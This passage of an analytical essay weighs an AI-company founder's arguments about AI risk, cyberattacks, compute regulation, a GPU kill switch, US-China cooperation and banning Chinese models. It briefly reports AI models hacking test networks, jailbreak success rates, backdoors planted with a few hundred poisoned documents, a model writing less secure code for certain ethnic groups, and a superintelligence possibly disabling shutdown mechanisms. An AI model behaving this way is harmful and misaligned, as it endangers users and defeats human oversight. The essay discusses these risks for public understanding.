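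The history supports him. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015, months before the company existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in the field have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, when there was hardly an industry to protect.

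However, Andreessen had already made a version of the charge that this doesn't answer. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers supported because they would profit from the ban. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* similarly accepts that the pessimists may have reached their views in good faith but argues that others are exploiting them. A company can also start out sincere and become self-interested once it has investors.

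It's more useful to look at which rules a company supports and who would gain from them than at the motives of OpenAI's founders in 2015. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Crivello supported, which counts against the view that the company wants whatever regulation it can get. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, perhaps on principle or perhaps because it expected to have more influence over them.

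### Murderous and skilled

Crivello thinks the misuse argument is the part of his case that nobody can reasonably reject. He credits its main idea to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who he said had described an "invisible protection" that society has long enjoyed.

Crivello argues that some people want to kill as many others as they can, but very few of them know how. Skilled people are less likely to want this, because the years it takes to acquire a skill tend to socialise them and give them something better to do, such as earning a good living as a chemist or programmer. He mentioned the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, as an exception so unusual that people still remember him decades later. AI removes this protection by supplying the skill without the years of education. Crivello likes that AI can also let a 17-year-old with 10,000 AI employees compete with Coca-Cola from a bedroom, but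 he doesn't see how anyone could have that benefit without the danger.

The change could be large. If, to use invented numbers, one person in 100,000 wants to commit mass murder and one in 10,000 has the skill, about eight people in the world would have both, assuming the desire and the skill are unrelated. Crivello's point about education implies there would be fewer. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would be 80,000.

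Skill is only one of the obstacles. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people in 17 years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, its own laboratories and plenty of money. In 1995 it released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a competent attack could have. A chatbot could have helped with some of the cult's mistakes, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, make the weapon work and avoid getting caught. Hacking has fewer of these obstacles because most of the work happens on a computer.

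Crivello's main example is a cyberattack, which he called bad but not existential. In his scenario, the power grid goes down one morning. Telephones, television and banking fail too, and nobody knows what has happened. Transport stops and people in the cities begin to starve. Engineers get the grid running, and the hackers take it down again, perhaps for a month or three. The attackers could be China or Russia, a terrorist group, or an amateur with a good enough AI model.

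Something like the first morning of Crivello's scenario has happened. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. In Crivello's scenario the attackers keep getting back in faster than the engineers can disconnect the affected systems, and he didn't explain how. The scenario also has little bearing on extinction, except perhaps indirectly, if a country in that state handles its next crisis badly.

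### Attackers and defenders

People usually tell Crivello that AI will defend us against AI. He answers that a new technology need not help defenders as much as it helps attackers, and that even if it did, defenders would be slower to use it. He asked who would adopt AGI first, hackers in Russia or Bank of America and PG&E, the Californian power company. He thought the hackers might be as much as a few years ahead, and said he had not heard "a single quality rebuttal".

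AI models have become better at attacking computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. AISI's experts had built weaknesses into that network. They then built a harder one, Zero Energy, which had gone through a security design review and had no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, broke in on all 12 attempts, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

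AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with a competent security team would be harder to rob, and a power station's control systems are a different kind of target. The models also aren't superhuman at everything. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that this slightly older model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none of the elite ones.

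Crivello said in 2024 that "we are about to give a superhuman cyber hacker to everyone". So far, his prediction about the hacker has held up better than his prediction that everyone would get one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got through, although someone who keeps trying risks drawing attention to their account.

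Open-weight models have no such gatekeeper. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that they trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that the current gap may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. If they keep pace, defenders have roughly half a year between when a new ability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it.

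Some defenders are using the time. OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing. Days later it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Many of them had found that the ordinary models refused to help. The British government has been testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, a project it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. This is quicker than Crivello's "few years", at least for organisations with that kind of access. A regional power company could take longer, since it may run decades-old equipment that can't be switched off for an update whenever a model finds a flaw.

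Attackers have also moved quickly. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). But the NCSC said the attackers were using existing techniques faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

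Crivello was therefore mostly right about the race, and his second answer looks better than his first. The NCSC's account suggests that defenders already know what to do but many haven't done it, which is what he expected of banks and utilities. It doesn't suggest that AI has given attackers a trick that defenders can't match. It also suggests that the months of blackouts he described are less likely for any utility that takes basic security measures.

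### Sceptics who take AI seriously

Crivello mostly answers easy objections, from people who think AI is overhyped or that the fear of it is a racket. Some of the better sceptics think neither. In the interviews, he hasn't addressed their arguments, which aren't directed at him.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They say AI is getting very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but not at open-ended ones, and that this gap is growing. They think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

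This is a serious challenge to a takeoff of 1 to 4 years. Some parts of AI research are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster, but it is harder to check whether an idea is worth a month of computing. If AI stays weak at such choices, people will still have to make them and will set the pace of research. Crivello could reply that an AI company doesn't need permission from slow institutions to improve its own models, so the rest of the world could change little until late in the takeoff.

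Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is more doubtful about the technology. In *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a *New Yorker* essay from August 2025, he argued that making models bigger no longer improved them as much as it once had, and that the newer training methods were a weaker substitute. The hacking results of 2026 count against that argument. He also argued that people who worry about superintelligence spend so long working out its consequences that they forget it is hypothetical, and this point has held up better. A related criticism applies to Crivello, who says a lot about how fast superintelligence will come but very little about why it would turn on people.

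Kapoor and his co-authors agree with Crivello that institutions are slow. They therefore expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, while he expects hackers to use AI before institutions adapt. Both can be true, since a criminal can use a new tool without waiting for a bank to reorganise. The three researchers call society's resilience to attacks and accidents the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and resilience is also what a city would need most if its power grid went down.

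## What he wants governments to do

Crivello has proposed little that would make society more resilient. He mostly wants governments to control the chips and the models themselves.

Crivello, a libertarian, expects governments to get 90% of AI regulation wrong, but he accepts this because extinction may be at stake. That makes sense only if some of the rules lower the risk, so a lot depends on whether the 10% they get right includes the rules that would prevent a disaster.

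### Why he gave up on self-regulation

In May 2024, Crivello posted on X that OpenAI had pulled a bait-and-switch on safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's team on aligning superintelligence, left that month, and Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Crivello's post implied that OpenAI had attracted these people with a promise it never planned to keep.

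A few weeks later, on The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the milder account, which blamed growth and competition for the broken promise. OpenAI reminded him of the chaos at Uber, which had hired about 800 people a month while he was there. He argued that OpenAI was acting rationally when it spent its computing power on making models more capable instead of safer.

The case for regulation is stronger if OpenAI was responding to competition than if it lied. More honest managers could fix a problem caused by lying, but if competition would push any managers the same way, someone outside the companies has to set a rule that binds all the competitors.

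### Reports and safety plans

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a modest rule of this kind. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the federal government and share its safety test results. Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution that week that he was pleasantly surprised. He had feared that elderly politicians would demand a report from anyone who installed Microsoft Office in an AI, but they had regulated computing power, which made sense to him.

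He also saw loopholes in a limit on operations. It covers fewer dangerous models as algorithms improve, and researchers can make a model more capable by other means, such as reinforcement learning. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take an eighth of that two years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Labenz mentioned proposals for a threshold that falls over time, but thought it would be even harder to win support for them.

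Crivello pointed out that the order was not a law. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

California's SB 1047, a bill that did not become law, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and, at first, used more than 10^26 operations in training. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In June 2024, Labenz said that he and Crivello were both inclined to support the bill as a starting point. Crivello was vaguer in that conversation, saying that whatever people thought of the details, this was the debate the country needed.

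The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Crivello made a similar complaint about the executive order. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by the same senator that mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

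### An off switch for the world's AI chips

Crivello never thought reports would be enough. In 2023, he most wanted a switch that could turn off every data-centre GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs large AI models.

Many technologists would rather regulate uses of AI than the technology itself, for example by applying medical rules to medical AI. Crivello answered by comparing objects of increasing danger. Nobody restricts forks, but he thinks AR-15 rifles are dangerous enough that heavily regulating their sale saves lives. No government would let people stockpile enriched uranium, the most dangerous of his examples, even if they promised not to bomb anyone. He said the executive order only required the buyer to fill in a form.

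He also thought applications were too scattered to police, since any teenager in a garage can build one. Chips come from very few companies. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of those used for AI. A regulator could act on any of the three. Regulating chips instead of applications would spare companies like Lindy, but that doesn't weaken the argument about choke points.

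The uranium comparison is weaker when it comes to shutting down chips. Civilians can do without weapons-grade uranium, but the chips that might run a rogue AI also run drug research and fraud detection. Turning them all off would do serious damage, so officials would hesitate, perhaps for too long.

Crivello proposed putting a small receiver, like a phone's GPS receiver, in every H100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip. A central authority could stop them all with a satellite signal. Laptops and phones would keep working and would eventually become as powerful as an H100, but he thought the switch would give alignment researchers a few more years. Ideally, it would also work automatically, like the system the Soviet Union reportedly built to retaliate after a nuclear strike.

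He had many doubts about it. A superintelligence might hack the chips or the satellites first, and people might notice too late. He had no idea how a detector would recognise an AI going rogue, and he hadn't seen much research on the subject.

GPS signals are too weak to work well inside most large buildings, so a data centre would need an antenna on the roof, which somebody could unplug. A better design would make a chip stop unless it received new permission every few weeks, so that blocking the signal would turn the chip off. Neither design would affect chips already sold. Anybody who stole the codes could also shut down much of the economy.

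### A Manhattan Project for alignment

By June 2024, Crivello also wanted the government to fund work on alignment. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called for a "Manhattan Project for alignment" costing tens of billions of dollars. He also suggested forcing companies to spend as much money and computing power on alignment as they spend on training models.

Matching would mean half of the total, much more than the fifth that OpenAI had promised and failed to deliver. It would also slow the companies down, though not by much. A company with a fixed budget could afford half as much training, but one whose budget grew fourfold every year would make up the difference in six months.

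Defining alignment would be harder than finding the money. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a company could count nearly all of it towards the target. The original Manhattan Project had a clear test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded, but an AI model that behaves well in every test might still behave differently once it has real power. Crivello doubted that money would help much but thought the situation was bad enough to try everything.

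Labenz worried that the government would turn such a project into a race against China. Crivello didn't really dispute this. He expected politics to make the project ugly but thought it was still worth doing. He also didn't expect any of it to pass until AI had caused a catastrophe on the scale of 9/11.

### Whether rivals can cooperate

If one country slows AI development and another doesn't, the second may take the lead. In November 2023 Crivello said that people who thought this made cooperation hopeless had taken only the first course in game theory. The next course, he said, covers the solution, which is to have a small number of players who interact repeatedly. He thought AI met both conditions and that the United States could reach an agreement with China.

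The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each choose every year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single year, racing scores higher whatever the other country does, so both race and score 1, when they could have scored 3 by both holding back.

Repetition helps because each country can punish the other later. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races for good. Let w be the weight a country gives to next year's score compared with this year's. A country that holds back forever scores 3 every year, for a weighted total of 3/(1 − w). A country that races scores 5 now and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more. So Crivello is right that patient rivals can cooperate,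 provided each can tell when the other is cheating.

A decisive lead in AI could end the repetition, because a country that gets superintelligence first may no longer have to fear punishment. If q is the chance that racing wins such a lead, and the winner then scores 5 every year, racing is worth 5 + w(1 + 4q)/(1 − w). Cooperation then holds only if w is at least 1/(2(1 − q)). That minimum is 0.67 when q is 25% and rises to 1 when q is 50%, at which point no country that discounts the future at all will cooperate.

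But the winner might also lose control of its AI. If the chance of that is 10%, Crivello's figure, and it means extinction, then winning is worth only as much as cooperating when extinction counts as −15 a year: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3. A government that believes in the danger could easily value extinction lower than that and so prefer to cooperate, but one that thinks the danger is science fiction will race. The number of players matters less here than whether both governments believe Crivello's main claim.

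His fallback didn't need China's agreement. Because Nvidia is American, the United States could put the off switch in every chip it exports, or stop exporting them. That could work while China depends on American designs, but it is coercive and gives China a reason to build its own chips.

By July 2026 he sounded much more focused on competing with China. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "we do want the deck stacked against China" and that China must not win the race to superintelligence. He still expected the two countries to make a deal when it suited them both.

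### His change of mind on open-weight models

In his first two interviews on risk, Crivello was firmest about open-weight models, but he has since changed that position more than any other. In 2023 he wanted companies to stop releasing them. He thought Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, was safe enough. But he thought it would be "too late" if Llama 3 matched GPT-4, because someone could build an AGI from it and nobody could withdraw the model. Meta released a version of Llama 3 at about that level in July 2024, and nobody built an AGI from it.

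In June 2024 he said that if he were going to chain himself to a company's gate, it would be Meta's. He compared a model to a dense jungle that takes years to explore. A company might release a model that seems harmless, and six months later somebody might find the prompt that makes it dangerous. He argued that the usual benefits of open source didn't apply, because customers can already adapt a closed model through its maker's service and nobody can audit a model by reading its weights. But anyone who has the weights, he said, can strip out the safeguards.

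Labenz replied that safety research needs those weights. Outside researchers had used Llama models to study how language models work internally, and they couldn't have learned the same things from a much weaker model. Crivello thought vetted researchers could work with secret models, much as physicists worked in secret on the Manhattan Project. That would work for a few hundred people with clearances, but it would shut out students and small groups without connections. It would also let the government or the companies decide who checks their work.

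By July 2026 he was undecided. He still thought open models might increase existential risk, but he put that aside and said "God bless open source", which he called important for innovation and for companies including his own. Lindy's dependence on cheap open models may have influenced him. The evidence had also changed, because companies had released several generations of open models without a catastrophe.

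### Banning the models he uses

He was not undecided about China. Shortly before the July interview he had published a blog post calling for a ban on Chinese models, and in the interview he asked for a "sweeping ban" in the United States, whether the models were open or closed. He gave four reasons:

- **Unfair competition.** Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. He said this costs them hundreds of millions of dollars where the original training cost billions.
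- **Propaganda.** When he asked his own product about Tiananmen, it refused to answer.
- **Control.** Agents do real work, and he didn't want the Chinese Communist Party running parts of the American economy.
- **National champions.** He thought the United States should protect its AI companies for the sake of national security.

None of the four is an extinction risk. The third comes closest, since a hidden instruction in an agent could do real harm, though that danger isn't limited to Chinese companies. There is some evidence for the worry. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026) cites research showing that 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and a report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek writes less secure code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Lohn cited both to explain why China's own government is wary of what developers can put into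 a model.

Lindy was running on DeepSeek while Crivello said all this. According to the interview notes, the model was about 100 times cheaper than the alternative, or 50 times after efficiency losses, which cut a $50,000 bill to $1,000. He called his position a coordination problem. If Lindy alone gave up Chinese models, its competitors would undercut it, so he wanted the government to ban the models for everyone.

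I find this defence mostly convincing. It has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, and someone can consistently follow a rule he would vote to change. A ban would also probably hurt Lindy more than some of its rivals, because its new product competes with one from Anthropic, which has its own models. But the defence justifies using DeepSeek, not advertising it, and Slashdot quoted a CNBC report that named Crivello among technology bosses "publicly touting" Chinese models as a way to cut costs.

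### The case against a ban

Labenz thought it was odd to object to distillation when American companies had trained their models on everybody's writing, presumably including China's, without asking. Crivello replied that anyone can train on public writing, whereas distillation lets a competitor copy the expensive result. He compared protection against distillation to drug patents, saying that without patents drugs would be cheap but there would be no new ones. The comparison leaves out that a patent expires and that its owner has to publish the invention, while AI companies keep their inventions secret.

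On national champions, Labenz said that the leading American companies were doing fine. Crivello conceded that this was his weakest argument.

Labenz responded to the worry about control by saying that most American companies run Chinese models on American servers, so China cannot switch them off. He was also optimistic that researchers would find hidden instructions by examining the models' inner workings. He suggested audits and compulsory insurance instead of a ban, and companies that use DeepSeek would pay higher premiums than those that use Anthropic's Claude. Insurers would struggle to set a price because they have no record of claims for a backdoor that might affect every customer on the same day.

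Crivello said he would be open to this, but asked who would pay to clean up a Chinese model when customers hardly care what it says about Tiananmen. He therefore proposed an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. The regulator would test models and admit Chinese ones that someone had retrained to remove the problems. This is much milder than a sweeping ban. It is also open to his own objection that nobody knows what is inside these models, because behavioural tests won't detect a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase unless they include that phrase.

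Labenz's last objection was that the two countries may one day need to slow AI down together, and he thought a ban would do China little harm while adding to the distrust. Crivello answered that countries with vicious disagreements still make deals when it is in their interest. Labenz wasn't sure the two countries could set aside their pride to do so.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was already considering a ban after the success of Kimi, another Chinese model. Nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published a letter against banning open weights, and OpenAI signed it days later.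 CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the signers also defended distillation as a technique every major lab uses. Some signers had money at stake. The head of AI at Replit, a coding company, told Fortune that Chinese models could put pressure on prices (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

Anthropic did not sign. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, the company opposes a blanket ban on open weights but favours measures against distillation by Chinese companies. Crivello said he held the same position as Anthropic and had posted it on X first, though a ban on every Chinese model seems to go further.

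Others have proposed narrower rules. An article in War on the Rocks treats distillation as a normal technique and proposes punishing only industrial-scale fraud. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison (2026) quoted in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, would instead stop American AI companies from forbidding distillation, at least by other American companies. The Atlantic Council published a case for regulating conduct instead of code. Crivello does have allies, including Sobolik, whose *America's NIMBY Problem* compares Chinese models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that both American parties came to regard as a security risk.

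A ban would do little about the dangers Crivello usually warns of. A criminal in Russia could still download Kimi, and American companies would keep building more powerful models. A ban might even speed up their work. Crivello told Labenz that many of the "doomers" he knows support open models because cheap copies take revenue from the leading companies, which slows progress. He agreed that open models have this effect and counted it as a reason for the ban, though about ten minutes earlier he had said that takeoff had begun and nobody had worked out alignment.
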